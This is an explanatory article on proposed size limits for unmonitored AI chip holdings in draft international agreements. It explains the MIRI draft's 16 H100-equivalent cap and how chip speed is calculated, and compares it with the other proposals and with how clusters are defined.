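# Proposed size limits on unmonitored AI chip holdings in draft international agreements

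## Why a draft agreement would limit chips that nobody monitors

Training a modern AI model takes a large number of specialised chips. Several people who want governments to halt or slow AI development have therefore proposed international agreements that would put most of the world's AI chips under inspection. These proposals usually let a person, a firm or a university keep a few chips without inspection. A holdings limit is the size of the largest set of chips that may stay unmonitored. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets the limit at the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. No such limit is in force anywhere.

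### Chips, operations and speed

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Researchers began to train neural networks on chips originally developed for rendering images around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Sastry and colleagues reserve the term "AI chip" for high-end data-centre chips. Scher and colleagues would also count hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for AI, and they concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips. Their rules would therefore cover any set of chips that is fast enough and that its owner could configure for AI work, whatever the maker calls it.

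Discussions of these limits use two units with confusingly similar names. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast the hardware runs. Dividing the first by the second gives the time the run takes. An H100 chip performs at most 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a run of 10²² FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) would take a single H100 about ten million seconds, or 117 days, at that speed. It would take longer in practice, because real workloads reach only part of the peak speed.

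The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, a unit of speed equal to one H100, because counting chips individually would treat weak and powerful ones alike. MIRI, which published the draft, states in its May 2026 plain-language version, the *Summary*, that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A typical home computer would therefore be between a tenth and a third of an H100-equivalent.

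Behind this unit stands a second measure, total processing performance (TPP), which corrects for the length of the numbers a chip works on. Many AI chips get through more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so a bare count of operations would depend on which format the manufacturer chose to advertise. TPP multiplies speed by bit length:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

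The score includes a factor of 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. A chip that scores 7,920 counts as half an H100-equivalent. The measure ignores memory, which also affects how well a chip trains models. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think memory matters less than operations per second.

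### The MIRI draft

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published the draft in November 2025 as members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The draft is meant to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until the risks are under control, which the four authors think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto, and a technical staff called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. Training runs of up to 10²² FLOP would need no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors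 and accept monitoring. Larger runs would be illegal. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training of an existing model.

The draft agreement sets its top training threshold below the amount of compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. The proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. Under that treaty, the great naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships to meet the agreed limits. The separate post-training limit addresses existing models, which a treaty cannot recall. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and many were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. Governments cannot realistically stop people from running those models, but they might stop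 people from substantially improving them.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use the number of training operations as a proxy. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they set the limits low. A reader may find the limits too low, or think the whole halt unwarranted. The reasoning about chip holdings that follows does not depend on the exact figures, because any cap on training runs creates the same problem of checking compliance.

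### From a ban on training to a limit on holdings

Suppose that governments have agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They then need some way to tell whether anyone is breaking the ban. Watching the software is close to hopeless, since people can copy code, data and finished models at almost no cost. Chips are another matter. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power a good handle for regulators:

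- Large-scale training is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity.
- Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a given user.
- Computing power is easy to measure and report.
- A handful of companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC needs.

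Inspectors who know where a set of chips is, and who has access to it, can judge what it is being used for. They cannot do this for chips in an unknown warehouse, whose owner is limited only by how long a computation takes. That time depends on the number of chips. At full 16-bit speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need less than 12 days.

A ban on large training runs is worth little if anyone may keep a thousand chips out of inspectors' sight, though it loses almost nothing if people keep one each. Scher and colleagues therefore add a second rule, which caps the operations per second that an owner can command without supervision. They aim to make a banned run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow", so that the hardware needed to do it quickly stays where inspectors can look.

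Scher and colleagues argue that the milder option of tracking only newly made chips would not be enough, even if those chips soon outnumber the old ones, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the total. This seems right, since a thousand hidden H100s can train the same model however many other chips exist. Relying on owners to volunteer their chips would also be inadequate, because some would refuse, and even willing governments would suspect each other of holding some back.

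Sastry and colleagues advise against monitoring every chip. The first safeguard they list is to exclude small-scale computing from regulation, and a main reason for their safeguards is that careless controls threaten privacy. They were surveying policy options, not proposing a halt, so a limit above zero on unmonitored chips applies this advice within a much stricter scheme than they had in mind.

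The argument assumes that training is the dangerous activity and that running existing models is mostly safe, an assumption that has weakened since the draft came out. Scher and colleagues wrote that once some model can do a substantial part of AI research, an agreement has to control how people run models as well as how they train them. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously have that ability. On 29 November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". The prime minister read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, in a session that Byrne (2026) transcribes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Chips too slow to train a forbidden model might still run a capable one.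 They could run far fewer copies than a data centre can, so this may weaken the case for a small exemption only modestly, but a limit based on training times alone does not address the risk.

### What monitoring would involve

Under the draft agreement, a company with 200 H100s in its own server room would be well over the limit for unmonitored chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, its government would have to locate the chips, make sure they were in a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, and register their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections to each other. The government would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Selling or moving the chips would require 14 days' notice and the Body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could hide working chips by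 reporting them as broken.

Knowing where the chips are is only half of it, because the agreement would still permit most of what owners do with them. The company could go on running existing models, or do work that has nothing to do with AI. What inspectors would check is that nobody was using the chips for a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues list several methods:

- inspectors on the premises and tamper-proof cameras
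- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- declarations by the operator of what the chips have been computing, some of which inspectors would run again to see whether the results match
- mechanisms on the chips themselves, including one for switching them off remotely

The Body could also restrict the hardware. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a cluster with slow network cables could run models but not train them. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

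Much of this is physically intrusive. According to the paper, less intrusive methods would be preferable, but the security features of current chips are probably too weak to stop an owner from getting round remote monitoring. The paper cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. Until such mechanisms exist, inspectors need physical access to the machines.

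The draft agreement does not require governments to take ownership of chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands. Smaller sets are harder to monitor because inspectors cannot sit in thousands of server rooms, so a company with 200 chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not think this is especially onerous, since many firms already rent computing power that way. It would probably be a greater burden on a hospital that bought its own machines to keep patient records in the building. Scher and colleagues do not rule out compulsory purchase, and mention that the United States might carry out the consolidation under the Takings Clause of its constitution, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

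### Where politics stands in December 2026

No treaty limits holdings of unmonitored AI chips. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and they offered the text for governments to have ready if that changed. Governments have since become noticeably more worried about AI, but the documents they have produced are not agreements of this kind.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for AI in general, not the superintelligence of the MIRI draft.) The companies promised four layers of control over their most advanced models: internal safeguards, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor, and an independent committee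 of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), although the signatories allow that laws might follow. The detailed account of its terms in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) includes no ceiling on training compute and no number of chips, even though Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, signed the accord. The companies and the auditors they hire would do the checking, with no role for foreign inspectors.

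Britain's proposal is international, but it names no amount of compute either. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), sets out four principles: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told the committee that the principles should start a conversation. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues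 that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both sides' wording, which mentions neither chips nor limits on training. MIRI's sketch of a gradual route to an agreement includes official channels like these in its second stage, when the two countries would also start telling each other about the hardware behind their most consequential AI systems and giving notice of major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after that.

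## Choosing a kind of limit: the proposals of 2024 to 2026 compared

Researchers and campaigners have proposed limits ranging from eight chips to about 100,000, and a few of their proposals do not count chips at all. Some of this variation reflects disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but much of it arises because the proposals limit different things: the chips in one place, the speed of one AI system, the fraction of the world's chips that inspectors fail to track, or the way a company divides up its own computing.

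### Eight chips or sixteen

The smallest figure comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They suggest that international monitoring should begin once someone has more than eight of the most advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the H100) of 2024. A sample treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues also chose 16 for the MIRI draft, two months after the book came out. The two treaty texts define the chip limit in almost the same words, but the website version would put a 15-member council in charge, while the MIRI draft starts with only the United States and China.

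Neither the note to the sample treaty nor Scher and colleagues explain why the limit doubled from eight to 16. The note gives only a reason to tolerate 16, which is that although it is twice what the book presents as a clearly safe limit, it is "likely still safe for some time yet". Scher and colleagues write that smaller sets of chips are harder to find, and that they picked 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible. They also name eight as a level to which the limit might have to fall. H100s often come in servers of eight, so inspectors would have to find everyone with at least two such servers under a limit of eight, but only those with at least three under a limit of 16.

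The book defines its limit by the year of the chip, which leaves the permitted computing speed unclear. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, is a little more than twice as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. Eight B200s come to about 18 H100-equivalents, which is over the limit in both treaty drafts. The note on the website makes sense only if the book's eight chips are H100s or similar. The drafts avoid this problem by defining a unit of speed, though they describe their thresholds as guesses that need further study.

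### Limits thousands of times higher

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two caps that are much more permissive than these. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. He would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit on a training run, and the speed at which an AI system operates at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 990 trillion operations per second per H100, that speed equals about 101,000 H100-equivalents, more than 6,000 times the MIRI draft's holdings limit.

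The speed cap, however, limits the computing that goes into one AI system's outputs, not the number of chips a company holds. A company could own a million H100s and comply as long as no single system ran on more than about 101,000 of them at once. The speed cap also leaves a forbidden training run within reach, because a cluster running at exactly 10²⁰ FLOP/s would perform 10²⁷ operations in ten million seconds, or 116 days. The proposal relies on its cap on total computation alone to prevent such a run. The MIRI draft also slows a banned run by limiting the number of chips. At its limit of 16 H100s, performing 10²⁴ operations would take about two years.

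The speed cap does address the running of finished models, which a limit derived from training times leaves out. Aguirre wants to stop AI systems from "operating too quickly" as well as from being too powerful, and a system on 101,000 chips could still do a great deal of work. He admits that a limit on computation is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, unlikely to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society. The caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and for less extreme systems he relies on legal liability and safety regulation. He also wants a light scheme that places requirements on only a few large companies.

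The closest equivalent to a holdings limit in Aguirre's proposal is its reporting threshold. Developers would report the computation behind any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in operation. Aguirre converts that speed to roughly 1,000 H100s, about 63 times the MIRI draft's limit, or about 100 B200s. These figures imply that a B200 is ten times as fast as an H100. The two conversions presumably use different numerical precisions, since a B200 is only a little more than twice as fast on 16-bit numbers. Stating the threshold in total processing performance would avoid the ambiguity.

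*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also gives 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster, along with 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, as examples of thresholds that regulatory proposals often cite. It was written by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, most of whom are independent researchers and one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would let governments stop training runs above a critical size. Experts would meet regularly to revise whatever threshold governments chose.

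A limit could also account for memory speed and the connections between chips, but Al Ramiah and colleagues think these measures are too complicated and variable to be a clear trigger, so they would keep them for secondary checks. They reject tests of a model's abilities as the main trigger because such tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

Aguirre would build some limits into the hardware, as would Al Ramiah and colleagues. Each chip could carry a list of the other chips it may communicate with, which would cap the size of a cluster. Alternatively, a large cluster could shut down automatically when it passed a threshold. Existing chips would complicate any such plan, because these limits would not work on chips that lack the necessary features.

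*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, relies more on prohibition. Aguirre, who endorses it, says it would put all frontier AI development under a single international body and ban whole categories of activity, whereas his own restrictions are graduated. He expects it to need even more political will than his caps. His description focuses on who may build advanced AI and gives no figure for hardware.

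### Shares of the world's chips and of a company's computing

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. AI would keep advancing under supervision. According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would scale up rapidly in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade at the level of human geniuses while researchers worked on keeping such systems under control. Companies would then deploy millions of them.

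According to the same summary, the two countries would track 98.5% of chips, using audited facilities called whitesites. The remaining 1.5% looks like a margin for chips that inspectors miss, not an allowance that owners may claim. The scenario gives a range for the unmonitored share of computing, with about 0.1% at the most optimistic end.

The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan and sets out its rules for chips. Factories, buyers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The post mentions no exemption for anyone with only a few AI chips. It separates hardware by type, so phones and laptops, which do not contain chips of this class, would need no licence.

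*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) focuses on a different share, the portion of a company's computing used for research that makes AI more capable. It proposes that each AI company log the chip-hours used by everything it runs and separate this research from all other work. The company would publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. AI development would slow because companies used less computing to improve it, but their chips would stay in use.

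A scheme like this does not limit how many chips anyone holds, and it cannot replace such a limit, because an audit of a company's own logs misses work done elsewhere. Dean and Larsen count outside computing among the ways of cheating that worry them most. They think additional measures could keep the error in the reported shares to about 6%, even when companies are under strong pressure to cheat. That is impressive for an audit, but for a company with a million H100-equivalents it amounts to 60,000.

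### A floor under verification

An agreement can also leave small holdings alone because nobody intends to look for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Scher and colleagues cite, covers only rules on large-scale AI, meaning thousands of chips at work for months. Inspectors would check what known data centres were doing. They would also search for hidden data centres and for scattered collections of chips large enough to break the rules, but not for anything smaller.

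Whether such a floor is safe depends on the training limit that goes with it. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for two months perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a floor at that scale fits a ban on runs of that size or larger. The MIRI draft sets its training limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same chips would reach in six days, so this floor is too high to use with that limit.

Arms control offers a precedent for leaving out what is difficult to detect. Scher and colleagues note that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests for this reason. The MIRI draft comes with a timetable that lowers the threshold in stages. Authorities would bring sets of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would spend the following two years tracking down the sets between 16 and 100, which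 is much longer than the 120-day deadline in the agreement itself. If the timetable is more realistic than the deadline, the practical limit for much of the first two years would be nearer 100 chips than 16.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it limits | Number | In H100-equivalents | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Chips held without monitoring | 8 of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 | About 8, as the sample treaty reads it | A clearly safe level |
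| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, book's website | Chips held without monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Likely still safe for some time; individuals rarely own so many |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Chips held without monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Banned runs become impractically slow; few hobbyists affected; smaller sets are hard to find |
| Aguirre, March 2025 | Total computation behind an AI output, and operating speed of an AI system | 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s | About 101,000 for the speed cap | A measurable backstop against superintelligence |
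| Aguirre, reporting level | Models that developers need not report | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | About 1,000 for the speed | Supplies the figures on which the caps depend |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Training runs and cluster speed | 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, quoted as examples | About 101,000 for the speed | Easy to measure, and works before dangerous abilities appear |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | What inspectors search for | Thousands of chips used for months | Thousands | The rules concern large-scale AI |
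| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Share of chips that nobody tracks | Reportedly 1.5% | 150,000 for every 10 million in the world | Neither the United States nor China could cheat on the deal |
| Dean and Larsen, November 2026 | Share of a company's computing spent on more capable AI | 20% in their illustration | No fixed number | Slows AI while companies go on serving customers |

### Does the number of hidden chips matter, or their share?

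Scher and colleagues argue that danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, a claim that is easier to judge with real quantities. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. It estimates that this was roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, which implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents.

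If inspectors tracked 98.5% of those two million chips, they would miss 30,000. Working together at full 16-bit speed, 30,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over nine hours, but they would need about 13 months to reach Aguirre's 10²⁷. That tracking rate would therefore be far too low to enforce the MIRI limit, though fairly reassuring under Aguirre's.

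China has only part of the world's chips. Worldwide, a gap of 1.5% comes to 150,000 H100-equivalents for every ten million, and a project with all of them could reach even Aguirre's ceiling in 78 days. This is the worst case, since it assumes that one party controls every missing chip and has connected them all. Some of the gap would be due to bad records, broken hardware and small owners who never registered. Still, the MIRI draft's training limit is so low that a cheat would need only a small part of the gap, perhaps a thousand chips.

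A fixed share also gets looser as the industry grows. If the number of chips in the world doubles and inspectors still track 98.5% of them, they miss twice as many chips, but the computation needed to train a given model does not double. This matters more for Plan A, which has rapid scaling in the early 2030s, than for the MIRI draft, which would let the governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

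The case for setting the limit as a share of the world's chips is that a government would probably gain little by cheating. Under Plan A, companies would publish the research behind their models and work under a common ceiling on computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's forecast that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. If the leader has 20% of the world's chips, the smallest of the ten has about 5%, more than three times what a hidden project could assemble from the missing 1.5%. A government that hid its chips would probably end up behind firms that worked in the open. If both Washington and Beijing understand this, neither has much reason to cheat, and each can tolerate some uncertainty about the other.

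Hidden chips would give a country a much larger advantage under a complete halt, when 100,000 of them could be enough to put it in the lead. A share-based target is therefore poorly suited to a long halt, though it suits an agreement that lets supervised projects continue. Plan A involves both situations, because its supervised projects continue until a planned pause in the mid-2030s. After that, a hidden project would be the only one advancing, and how long the pause could safely last would depend on how many chips that project had.

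Measuring hidden chips as a share of the world's total also helps governments decide how strict inspectors need to be inside known data centres. Suppose 0.1% of the world's chips are hidden. Once monitoring makes secret training on the other 99.9% about a thousand times slower, a cheat would do roughly as well with the hidden chips, and stricter monitoring gains little. If 1.5% are hidden, that point comes at a slowdown of only about 65 times. Governments can therefore use the share to decide whether to spend the next dollar on better monitoring of known chips or on the search for missing ones, but not to judge whether the result is safe.

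The deeper disagreement is about whether a lead protects anyone. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, threatens everybody, and that this "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They doubt that defences would keep up, since some technologies favour the attacker and a new kind of AI could invent others. If they are right, the open projects gain no protection from having 60 times as many chips as the hidden one. The hidden project's share of chips matters only if larger, supervised AI systems could contain whatever it built. Nobody has tested that, and it seems a lot to assume in a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe.

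Plan A leans towards absolute numbers for consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's current phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could assemble that many in secret. But if production were on course to reach about twice present levels, governments might have to limit it through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Like Scher and colleagues on AI chips, the planners ask how much hardware a dangerous project needs and whether anyone could collect it unnoticed.

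### What owners may keep and what inspectors may miss

Owners cannot follow a limit set as a share of the world's chips. The manager of a university laboratory with 40 chips can see that it exceeds a cap of 16, but she has no way of knowing whether those chips belong to the 1.5% of the world's stock that inspectors are prepared to miss. An agreement could include both kinds of limit, with the share as a standard for inspectors and the cap on each set of chips as a rule for owners.

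Whether the MIRI draft or Plan A is stricter depends on whether one compares the rules for owners or the tolerance for missed chips. If Plan A really has no exemption for small holdings of AI chips, it is stricter for owners, since someone with ten H100s would have to register under Plan A but not under the MIRI draft. Plan A's planners accept, however, that inspectors will miss a certain percentage of chips. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, give no figure for acceptable misses. They write that the coalition must be able to account for all covered chip clusters, and elsewhere that "no significant number" of chips should remain outside the system, but they do not say how many would be significant.

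A standard for inspectors is also hard to check, because nobody knows exactly how many chips exist. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling into China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That range spans more than 40 times the 30,000 chips that inspectors could miss in China while still meeting a target of 98.5%. Chinese officials may know about chips that American officials missed, and Beijing could declare them. But the United States would have to decide whether to believe the declaration, and a percentage calculated from such an uncertain total would not help it much. On Epoch AI's median figures, inspectors would have to find about 95% of the smuggled chips to reach 98.5%, even if they had already accounted for every other chip in the country.

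The cap on each set of chips also has a gap. Scher and colleagues base their case on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, but their limit restricts only the size of each set, not the number of sets. If 1,875 separate owners in one country each kept 16 H100s, all of them would be within the limit, and together they would have 30,000 chips, as many as a tracking rate of 98.5% would miss in China. At 2025 prices, those chips would cost a little under a billion dollars, which a large state could afford.

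Scher and colleagues give two reasons why a large unmonitored total is less likely, though neither puts a ceiling on it. First, new AI chips would go straight from the factory into declared facilities, so the unmonitored stock could not easily grow and should shrink as old chips wear out over a few years. Second, they do not expect many chips to be unaccounted for once authorities have catalogued the large sets. The draft therefore still has to keep separate small sets from working together, and the effectiveness of its limit depends on how well it defines a set.

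## Deciding which chips count as one holding

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents. It calls any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a greater combined computing capacity a "covered chip cluster". Working out the chips' speed under this definition is mostly arithmetic, though the result is less certain for the newest chips. Deciding which chips to add together is harder, and the draft leaves much of it open.

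### When separate chips become a cluster

Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

- Co-location: the chips are physically in the same place.
- Bandwidth: the connections between the machines that hold them carry more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in total.
- Joint work: someone has networked them to perform workloads together.

Chips need to meet only one of the tests to count as a cluster, so twenty H100s in unopened boxes in a warehouse are over the limit even though no cable connects them. Chips in different cities that work on one job also count as a cluster, even if the connection between them is slow. A cluster's capacity is the sum of its chips' peak scores, so switching some of them off does not reduce it.

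The draft does not define "physically co-located". One of its examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, so the building seems to be the unit. The definition also doesn't mention owners, so if three firms each rent space for one eight-chip server in the same commercial data centre, their 24 H100s form a covered cluster, though no firm has more than eight. Counting the chips together may not matter much in a data centre, which inspectors would probably visit anyway. But it would be absurd in a block of flats where 40 tenants own top gaming PCs, which together can come to about 17 H100-equivalents. A final text would need to specify whose chips in a building count together.

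The bandwidth test is meant to separate data centres from everyone else. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), 25 Gbit/s is slower than the connections between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Ordinary people would therefore not break the rule by accident. Nvidia lists a networking bandwidth of 0.8 terabytes per second (6,400 Gbit/s) for its eight-chip B200 server, which is 256 times the threshold. Inside the server, each chip exchanges data with the others at more than twice the server's networking bandwidth.

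The draft is less clear about how to measure the 25 Gbit/s threshold. It adds up the bandwidth between distinct machines but doesn't specify whether to count the cables' capacity or their actual traffic. For example, three servers in three buildings might have a separate 10 Gbit/s link between each pair. Each link is well below the threshold, but the total is 30 Gbit/s, so on a literal reading the servers are one cluster.

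The joint-work test covers chips that cooperate over slower links. It depends on what the owner does with the machines, which is much harder to observe than a building or a cable. The draft also does not settle whether machines that share a job queue are "networked to perform workloads together". Many organisations use software that sends each job in a queue to whichever machine is free. The machines share a network and, in some sense, a workload, but no two of them ever work on the same job.

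### One owner with several small sets

A company could keep eight H100s in each of ten offices, connected only by ordinary internet lines, and never use them together. It would own 80 H100s, five times the limit, but the draft would let all of them stay unmonitored because the limit applies to a cluster, not to everything a person or company owns.

The conditions are that owners may not combine or network small sets of chips into a covered cluster, rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

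Scher and colleagues probably intended the looser reading. The words "any set of AI chips" could support a stricter one, since the company's 80 chips are also a set. But the paragraph that exempts small stockpiles would then have little effect, and their commentary describes clusters as "sets of interconnected chips above a small size".

The draft also forbids governments to break up or reassign chips so that a covered cluster no longer counts as one. A company with 24 H100s in one room could not avoid registration by moving eight of them across town, but a company that already had 16 in one room and eight across town would have nothing to register. The two companies would then have the same chips in the same arrangement, under different rules. This is a reasonable way to stop evasion, but inspectors would have to know how each set of chips came to be where it is, and perhaps why.

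A limit per owner would avoid some of this, but it would need a record of who owns each chip. An earlier MIRI paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), recommends tracking chips from production through resale, in preference to tracking data centres. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of all loose chips of H100 speed and of every sale, but decided against it. Under their draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and spot new clusters, and the commentary applies this to sales above one H100-equivalent. Owners could also evade a per-owner limit by dividing chips among relatives or shell companies. The limit would still be the better rule for the company with ten offices, if governments were willing to keep the register.

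### From a data sheet to H100-equivalents

The limit in total processing performance (TPP) is 16 × 15,840 = 253,440. Advertised speeds usually already include the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so a chip's score is its advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The figure 15,840 in the draft can mislead a reader because it happens to be both the TPP score of a single H100 and the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

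Advertised speeds often need to be halved before they are used to calculate a score. Many chips have a "sparsity" feature that skips some multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero, and manufacturers often quote the doubled speed that results. The draft counts only the speed without sparsity. For example, NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists 3,352 trillion AI operations per second for the company's top gaming card, which is the 4-bit speed with sparsity. An owner who multiplied that by four would get a score of 13,408 and wrongly conclude that only 18 cards fit under the limit. Without sparsity, the speed is 1,676 trillion, the score is 6,704, and 37 cards fit.

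Nvidia rates a server with eight B200 data-centre chips at 36,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, which is 18,000 without it, or 2,250 per chip. Multiplying the per-chip figure by 16 bits gives each B200 a score of 36,000, or 2.27 H100-equivalents. Seven B200s score 252,000, just under the limit. Eight score 288,000, or 18.2 H100-equivalents, so a single eight-chip Blackwell server exceeds the limit.

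The table applies the same method to other chips, using figures from Nvidia and Google Cloud. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the table uses the highest score. The last two columns relate to the memory limit that MIRI added in 2026.

| Chip | TPP score | H100-equivalents | Most chips within the speed limit | Memory per chip | Most chips within 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 1.00 | 16 | 80 GB | 16 |
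| Google TPU v6e | 14,688 | 0.93 | 17 | 32 GB | 40 |
| Nvidia B200, eight-chip server | 36,000 | 2.27 | 7 | about 175 GB | 7 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, GB200 rack | 40,000 | 2.53 | 6 | 186 GB | 6 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.41 | 4 | about 260 GB | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin (preliminary figures) | 140,000 | 8.84 | 1 | 288 GB | 4 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 37 | 32 GB | 40 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 0.33 | 47 | 24 GB | 53 |
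| GeForce RTX 3090 | 2,278 | 0.14 | 111 | 24 GB | 53 |

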